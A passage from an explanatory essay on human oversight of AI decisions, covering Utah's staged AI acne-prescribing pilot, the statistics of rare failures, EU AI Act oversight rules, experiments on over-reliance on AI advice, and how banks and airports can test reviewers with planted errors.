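In stage 1 the doctors are in the loop. From stage 2 the system issues the first prescription under human-initiated control, because no doctor sees it beforehand. Acne treatment lasts for months, so a doctor who reads the case a week later can still stop a cream that irritates the skin before it does much harm, but can't undo a week of exposure during an undisclosed pregnancy. Acne is a sensible place to begin because most errors can be corrected before they do much harm. In general, the office is less willing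 to test an AI where the harm would be graver and less reversible.

To advance to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and, by its own account, no serious adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires that the system miss no hard stops. The office refers to "hundreds of cases" before the move to stage 2, which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

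Agreement of 95% is weaker evidence than it sounds. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The figure also doesn't distinguish a minor disagreement over the strength of a cream from a dangerous mistake. Doctors who see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view may agree because they trust it too much, so it would be better to have some prescribe without seeing it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* helpfully asks companies to compare how often doctors disagree with the AI with how often they disagree with each other. An AI that differs from doctors in 5% of cases is doing well if two doctors differ in 8%, but not if they differ in only 1%.

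An organisation should decide in advance which events will make it tighten control again, because after a failure people will feel pressure to explain it away. In Utah, the company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The system then stops prescribing on its own, and doctors go back to reviewing everything.

Less dramatic changes, such as a new version of the model or a new group of patients, should also send a system back a stage, because its record comes from the old version or the old group. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to offer the service from the age of 13. Results from adults would be a poor reason to start teenagers at stage 3. Control should also tighten if disagreements rise in the monthly sample, or if tests show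 that reviewers have begun to miss more errors.

Utah has already corrected one such mismatch. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fortune (2026) described this as clinical authority without human oversight, though in the first phase a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. Originally the whole service could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, a group of drugs that the system had handled only ten times could have moved to the second phase partly because of 240 renewals of common blood-pressure pills.

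Utah's medical board has raised concerns about how the state supervises the pilots, and Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the approach to Doctronic a "flawed regulatory playbook".

### Why a good record on easy cases proves little about rare ones

If a system has handled *n* cases without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about *3 ÷ n*. The rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 such cases, or 0.6% after 500. A rate of 0.6% would mean 300 serious failures among 50,000 patients.

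Fadul also points to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested before launch. A perfect record on that many cases would lower the limit to 0.03%, but only if they resembled those of the patients who now use the app. The rule assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones, which is often untrue for the cases that matter most.

Suppose one patient in 200 is pregnant and doesn't say so on the questionnaire. There is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no such case. In that case, the system would reach stage 2 with no missed hard stops and no evidence about how it handles a concealed pregnancy. Later checks might not reveal the problem quickly either. If the system issued three harmful prescriptions in a month and none of the patients reported a side effect, a 10% sample would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of them.

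Waiting for evidence from ordinary use is impractical when failures are very rare. Bosch and colleagues interviewed an architect working on driver-assistance systems who aims for a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. By the same rule, showing this from experience alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car.

Developers therefore have to look for rare cases instead of waiting for them. Nolla could write several hundred test cases about concealed pregnancy, drug allergies and skin cancers that resemble acne, and see how many the system passes to a doctor. Utah says that independent auditors also stress-test the systems' safeguards. An organisation can loosen control over common cases while people still approve the unusual ones, provided the system can recognise which cases are unusual. That ability needs its own test, because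 a system that misclassifies a rare case as ordinary won't send it to a person.

### Should the law require a person in the loop?

Supporters of requiring human review argue that a person can understand context that a system misses. For example, a fraud analyst who phones a customer can learn that a £6,000 payment is the deposit on a flat, which the payment history would not show. This argument is strong only when the reviewer has information beyond the system's score and time to use it.

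They also want somebody to answer for the decision. Many add an argument from dignity when the decision is whether to kill. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not hold the power of life and death over people. Greater accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, because it concerns who decides, not how often they are right. But an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds hardly weighs the life in question either, so the argument requires a person to deliberate properly before approving.

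Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions. Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. The agency could still use a human reviewer, but could count the reviewer as a safeguard only after someone had measured which errors the reviewer catches.

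The person may also end up with the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and its makers, by leaving the blame with a person who had little control over what happened. The Tempe crash is an imperfect example, because the operator was not watching the road, but the NTSB also blamed Uber. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

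Human review can fail even when the reviewer is not at fault. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists five places where it can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

Utah's arrangement could also produce a crumple zone. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a named doctor, who by stage 3 will not have seen most of them. The state has tried to keep the company responsible too. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla (2026) forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and the office requires it to insure against such harm or cover the cost itself.

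Some critics would move human judgement earlier. Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a last-minute override is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because time is short and information is poor. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives. Any white van they see might be harmless, so they must balance the risk of missing an attack against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks commanders and designers should set this balance beforehand, following military doctrine and law. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unexpected pattern of attacks, rather than second-guess individual targets.

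One objection is that combat is too varied for anyone to settle such things in advance. Santoro replies that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, a frightened soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. But the soldier may do better just by noticing that something is odd and holding fire, even without identifying the van correctly. A designer could build the same caution into the system, though only for kinds of oddness that the system can detect. Santoro also assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does. A soldier who has just heard over the radio that a clinic is moving its patients in a white van does know more, and should be able to stop the attack.

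Santoro answers the worry that nobody would be accountable by saying that everyone in the chain would be, to different degrees. Military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and intent, and courts could extend these distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. That seems right in principle, but in practice prosecuting one operator is much easier than tracing a death to a threshold that a committee chose three years earlier.

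Chiodo and colleagues prefer to involve people more deeply rather than earlier. A person who can only accept or reject a finished result, such as a single route from a car's navigation system, has little influence and may be especially prone to automation bias and fatigue. A driver who first chooses the departure time, the number of stops and the kind of road has shaped the route and understands it better. The disadvantage, in their view, is that responsibility becomes harder to assign as the contributions of person and machine mix. Deeper involvement also takes time, so it suits a doctor planning a course of treatment much better than a crew facing a missile.

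The objections to late approval are strongest when reviewers have little time, no independent information and a low measured catch rate. A law that required approval in those conditions would mostly produce sign-offs without real review. The objections are much weaker when reviewers have the time and the information, and a requirement can then stop an organisation from cutting the approval step to save money.

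### What the EU and the UN require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build those measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and decide not to use the system. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose people with the competence, training and authority for the job. These rules allow all three arrangements because they don't require a person to approve every decision. However, neither article sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could install a stop button and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

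These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delays the duties until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the act's third annex, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The bank's fraud model would probably fall outside that list, because the entry on credit excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. For high-risk AI inside products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give time for technical standards to be ready first. Those standards could supply the measurable requirements that Article 14 lacks.

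The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts there has worked on a draft text. Countries disagree about whether the rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty. For now, each country decides how much human control its weapons need, within the existing laws of war.

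## How to reduce over-trust and test whether review works

If reviewers miss too many errors, an organisation can try to help them catch more before it changes the oversight arrangement. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on volunteers who had no deadline and little to lose. A remedy that works in one experiment often fails in the next, so an organisation should measure its own reviewers' catch rate before and after trying one.

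### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

A bank can hide the fraud model's score until the analyst has read the account history and recorded a verdict. The analyst can then compare the two, and has a reason to look again if they disagree. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgement to make the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

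Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing techniques on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing techniques, others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

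When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing technique. For the full decision, which included the substitute, the difference was smaller (30% and 26%) and not statistically significant. The three techniques did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a delay.

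Forcing also recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong. Those who saw its suggestion immediately found it in 8%, and those with forcing in 27%. Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). By a rough calculation, forcing must therefore have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right.

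Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, provides better evidence for deciding first. Trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, and half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The analysis covered 72 people who answered before seeing the advice and 76 who saw it first.

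| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer despite wrong advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer with right advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the people who answered first did about as well as a third group who had no AI. The one-point difference when the advice was right was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss.

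People who make their own judgement before seeing an AI's answer can still over-trust it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays first, but wrong AI feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students.

Showing the AI's advice only when it contradicts the reviewer's answer might save time, but it leaves a mistake uncorrected when the reviewer and the AI both make it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 86 people and an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no advice appeared. Including cases where people gave in to wrong advice, the final answer matched the AI's mistake 38% of the time, compared with 28% when the advice appeared beside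 the faces from the start. Overall accuracy was about the same under both approaches. When no advice appears, it means only that the person and the AI agree, but a reviewer could easily take it as confirmation that the answer is right.

Letting people ask for advice did not improve overall accuracy either. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people requested the AI's verdict in 27% of trials, and then agreed with it more often than when it appeared automatically.

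The main drawback of deciding first is that the reviewer has to judge every case in full. If that takes 40 seconds, and checking a recommendation takes 15, then 120 alerts an hour need 1.33 analysts instead of 0.5. Deciding first can still reduce over-reliance under a moderate deadline. In the alien-prescription experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried people who answered first over-relied less than hurried people who saw the advice first. But the technique doesn't help if a veto window closes before the reviewer has read the case.

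### Explanations and confidence figures

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer check the system's reasons. According to a 2023 study of 731 people by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations help only if checking the reasons is easier than judging the case from scratch. For example, an analyst can easily check an alert that points to two card payments made in different countries ten minutes apart, but has little to verify when an alert lists "account age" and "payment size" as the main influences on the score.

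Explanations could also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could revise each answer after seeing advice from an AI that was right half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI.

The experiment showed little direct harm from explanations. Its published correlation implies that people who saw them abandoned about 0.3 more correct answers each, over 12 cars, than people who didn't. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The explanations also did not clearly help people correct their own mistakes.

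Matschak and colleagues base their warning on a statistical model of how people perceived the AI. People who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more correct answers. However, the researchers randomised only the explanations, and participants reported their attitudes after the task, so someone who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent for that reason. It is plausible but unproven that these attitudes lead people to give up correct answers, and the results give little reason to expect that adding an explanation will make review safer.

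A partial explanation may work better because the reviewer has to finish the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. But completing an explanation takes time, and even a full explanation can do harm under a deadline. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, hurried people who read ChatGPT's explanations gave up more of their correct answers.

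A system can also show how confident it is, so that the reviewer knows which cases to check more carefully. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference. In a face-matching experiment, 77 people could see or request a rating of how similar the two faces were. They seem to have requested it mostly when they already doubted the AI. They then followed the AI less, and did worse when the AI was right.

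How a system words its uncertainty may matter more than a numerical confidence rating. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and reported that over-reliance falls when an AI expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", or criticises its own answer. A short phrase takes a second or two to read, so it should fit most deadlines, but neither of the experiments with numerical ratings tested this. Software can also move low-confidence cases to the front of the queue, which takes none of the reviewer's time. Neither method catches errors that the system makes confidently.

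### Directing attention without recommending an action

A fraud model can flag a payment as unusual without suggesting whether to block it. The analyst then has no recommendation to accept and must look for a reason to act.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested how biased AI advice affected 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. The evidence for this remedy is unusually good because it helped experts as well as the public.

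Recommendations can also weaken the decisions that follow them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries. At critical moments, an AI either showed players the best move or only flagged the moment as important. Players who saw the best move usually did well at that point, but then played worse and more slowly without help. Players who got only the flag improved less at that moment but also played better afterwards. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from the flag alone, while weaker players got less.

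The chess AI was almost always right, so the experiment doesn't measure over-reliance on wrong advice. It is more relevant to reviewers who see some cases with a recommendation and others without one. People also need time to act on a warning. When speed matters most, Poulidis and colleagues suggest recommending the action outright, as a collision alert in a cockpit does. This is sensible if testing has shown that the recommendation is reliable, because the pilot won't have time to check it.

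### Training on the system's failures

A reviewer who has seen how a system fails knows what to look for. The trial with physicians in Pakistan showed that general training in AI is not enough. Kahn and colleagues conclude that training can reduce automation bias in the military, but their cadets differed from the public in ways other than training.

Seeing an AI fail may not be enough either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers didn't say whether the system had been validated, so participants probably assumed it had. Trainers should therefore tell reviewers which outputs were wrong and why, instead of expecting them to work it out.

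The best evidence for practice with real examples comes from airport security. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screeners needed both initial and repeated computer-based training to reach and keep a high detection rate. A bank could have its analysts spend an hour a month on old cases, including some that the model got wrong, and show them the correct answer after each. This takes analysts away from their work but adds no time to each decision, so it suits short deadlines better than forcing does. The bank has to replace the cases when it changes the model, because the new version will make different mistakes.

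### A second reviewer, or fewer requests

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second, working independently, catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. But two people who see the same misleading score tend to miss the same errors. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, the total falls to 72%. The second reviewer may also put in less effort after seeing that a colleague has approved the case.

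The second reviewer should therefore see neither the first verdict nor, if possible, the system's output. The two reviewers can work at the same time, so this need not delay a decision, but it doubles the staff time. It can also nearly double the share of correct outputs that are wrongly blocked. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and either can block an action, together they will block nearly 10%.

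An organisation can also have the person and the system judge each case separately, then use software to combine their verdicts. The person can't over-rely on the system because they never see its answer. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 face-matching study in which Phillips and colleagues combined one trained examiner's judgements with an algorithm's and got perfect accuracy.

Sending reviewers fewer decisions gives them more time for each. Suppose an analyst who sees every payment catches 20% of the model's errors. If software instead selects a tenth of the payments, containing half the errors, and the analyst catches 70% of those errors, the overall catch rate rises to 35%. The result depends on how well the software selects payments, since nobody reviews the other half of the errors.

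Approval requests can also cover larger choices, such as an agent's plan instead of each command. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, but no experiment has yet shown that they catch more dangers this way. Plan approval suits short deadlines if the reviewer can give it before the time limit begins. An approved plan still needs limits, because a plan that seems harmless can include a harmful command.

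### When deliberate friction is worth the delay

Deciding first and waiting 30 seconds are both forms of friction, which is effort or delay that a designer adds on purpose. Jovchevski and colleagues want decision-support systems to include friction that makes operators reflect, through tools they call "reflection machines" and "defeaters". In a simple version for a bank, an analyst might have to name one fact that would make the score wrong before accepting it.

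Friction slows every correct decision to stop a few wrong ones. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 decisions takes 8.3 hours in total. If 20 of the outputs are wrong and the wait reduces over-reliance by 16 percentage points, as forcing did for the choice of ingredient in the meal experiment, it prevents about three errors, and each takes more than two and a half hours to prevent. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong, preventing an error takes about 52 hours. Spending that long might be reasonable to prevent a dangerous prescription, but not to prevent a mistaken £5 refund.

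Friction can also make people reject good advice. Suppose the one-point loss in Yan's experiment was real, and the AI is right 99% of the time. Over 10,000 decisions, answering first would add about 16 right answers where the advice was wrong and lose about 99 where it was right. With a more accurate system, answering first would do even more net harm, unless a missed error is much more harmful than a mistaken override.

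The benefit of forcing techniques is uncertain. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric risk decisions in which three of them failed. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can increase automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who enjoy demanding mental work gain more from forcing, so it may be least useful to the reviewers who most need help.

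A designer can avoid much of the delay by adding friction only to decisions that are hard to reverse or unlike the cases in the system's tests. If 50 of the 1,000 decisions get the 30-second wait, the total delay is 25 minutes instead of 8.3 hours. Reviewers are also less likely to respond out of habit when prompts are rare. If the deadline is shorter than the wait, the friction would use up the whole veto window, so the designer has to find the time elsewhere.

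### How airports plant errors

The people in an experiment may be very unlike an organisation's own reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of AI explanations and found that nine reported automation bias and four did not. In all four studies that found no automation bias, experts did tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that found it used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. An organisation therefore needs to test its own reviewers, and airport security has an established way to do this.

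Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether to have each one searched. Real bombs and guns are so rare that a screener might miss one without anybody knowing. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports the weapon and gives feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found a catch rate of 88% at one European airport in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Under EU rules, a screener at many airports who falls below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

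The projected images also make targets less rare, which should help screeners notice them. The measured catch rate may therefore be higher than it would be without the projected images, so an airport that stopped using them couldn't assume its screeners would still catch 88%.

The method works only if the planted threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% of those images contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags and suitcases. A screener who learns to spot unrealistic images will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

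As with over-reliance, the catch rate means little without a figure for the opposite error. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes of a decision, including the miss and the false alarm. For a reviewer of AI decisions, the equivalent of a false alarm is a wrongful override, which means rejecting a correct output.

### Planting errors in an AI system's output

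A bank can test its fraud analysts in the same way:

1. Collect mistakes that the model has really made, and change the names and amounts. Include payments that it should have flagged but didn't, because reviewers make omission errors too.
2. Mix them with ordinary cases and ask analysts who won't take the test to pick out the planted ones. Replace any that they can identify as fakes.
3. Tell the reviewers that the bank plants errors, but not when. Secret tests could make them distrust their managers.
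4. Insert the errors into the normal queue at a low rate, such as one in 200, at busy and quiet times and throughout the shift. Keep the usual deadlines.
5. Make sure that an approved error can't take effect. The software should cancel the payment and tell the analyst as soon as they decide.
6. Record whether the reviewer caught the error, which evidence they opened and how long they took. Have a second person judge a sample of ordinary cases without seeing the outcome, to find wrongful overrides.

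A low rate of planted errors matters because they make the test less like the normal job. If the model makes one real mistake in 1,000 decisions, planting one in every 200 means analysts see errors six times as often as before. A higher rate would give results sooner but make the test even less realistic.

The workload in a test matters because reviewers' behaviour can change as they work. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to classify 50 short biographies with help from an AI that was wrong one time in five. Among those who did all 50 in one session, the trend line for over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first block of five to 60% in the last. Time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to ten among those who saw no explanations. A test of only the first ten cases would have missed most of this change. The study was small,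 and splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly help, so growing trust in the AI may explain the change as well as tiredness does.

For a person on the loop, the test should also include a drill. The tester starts a harmless fault, times how long the supervisor takes to stop it, and compares that with the time budget. Under human-initiated control, there may be no reviewer to test, so the bank can instead feed the system payments just outside its limits to see whether it leaves them alone, and plant errors in Monday's log to see whether the manager notices them.

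### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the analysts catch 24 of 30 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 80%, but luck plays a large part in such a small test. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show this uncertainty, is:

*(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)*

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 24 out of 30 caught, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The bank can't tell from this test whether its analysts miss one error in ten or more than one in three.

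Even if the analysts catch all 30 errors, their true miss rate could be nearly 10%. The upper limit is three divided by the number of cases, here 3 ÷ 30. To show a miss rate below 1%, they would have to catch 300 in a row.

| Purpose of the test | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a catch rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points | About 60 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | About 250 |
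| Have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% | About 80 before and 80 after |
| Show a miss rate below 1% | 300, with none missed |

If one in 200 payments contains a planted error, an analyst who handles 400 payments a day sees two planted errors a day and takes three weeks to see 30. Ten analysts together see 300 in the same time. But the team's catch rate can be 80% even if two analysts catch only 20% of the errors and the other eight catch 95%, so the bank also needs to look at each person's results.

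It should do so cautiously, because if the bank sets a pass mark of 24 out of 30, an analyst whose true catch rate is exactly 80% has a 39% chance of failing. A poor score justifies more practice and another test, but not dismissal. The Wilson interval also assumes that each result is independent, so it understates the uncertainty about the team when the same few people supply all the results.

The bank can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors get through. If analysts catch 80% of planted errors and caught 40 real ones last month, there were probably about 50 real errors, and about ten took effect. Because the interval for the catch rate runs from 63% to 90%, the number that took effect could be from about four to 24. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

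### Signs that a review is only nominal

A review is nominal if the reviewer signs off on decisions without examining them. An auditor can look for signs of this in ordinary records before testing the reviewer with planted errors, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell | Change to make if the review is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The system is nearly always right | See whether they catch planted errors | Send fewer requests, or ask for a judgement before showing the output |
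| Reviews take less time than reading the case | The reviewer read it earlier, or the answer is obvious at a glance | Check when they opened the evidence, and time a careful colleague | Add reviewers, slow the flow or drop the output target |
| Nobody ever overrides the system | There were no errors, or reviewers get them fixed informally before deciding | Plant errors, and ask what happened to the last person who overrode it | Give reviewers the authority to override, and protect them from blame for honest mistakes |
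| A few reviewers make most of the overrides | They get the hardest cases | Give everyone the same mix of right and wrong outputs | Retrain those who miss errors, or those who reject correct outputs |

Simple arithmetic makes some of these signs more convincing. If a case file has 600 words and people read about 240 words a minute, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on it can't have read it all. A reviewer who has overridden nothing after a few cases may still be attentive. If the system is wrong 1% of the time and an attentive reviewer catches 80% of its errors, that reviewer has a 45% chance of overriding nothing in 100 cases, but only about a 0.03% chance in 1,000.

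The bank can use the results of the planted-error test to choose more specific changes. If reviewers never open the evidence, the bank can put it on the first screen and hide the score until they have given a verdict. If they open the evidence but follow the system anyway, it is better to have them practice on the system's past failures and to replace its recommendations with flags.

If reviewers do well in quiet periods and badly in busy ones, the bank needs more staff or fewer alerts. If reviewers get worse during a shift, the bank can rotate them sooner and cut routine requests. Reviewers who catch most errors but also reject many correct outputs need to see how often their overrides were right. Adding friction would probably make them reject even more.

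The bank should then repeat the test with new planted errors, because analysts may remember the old ones. If the catch rate stays too low, the bank should stop counting the review as a safeguard and switch to another arrangement.
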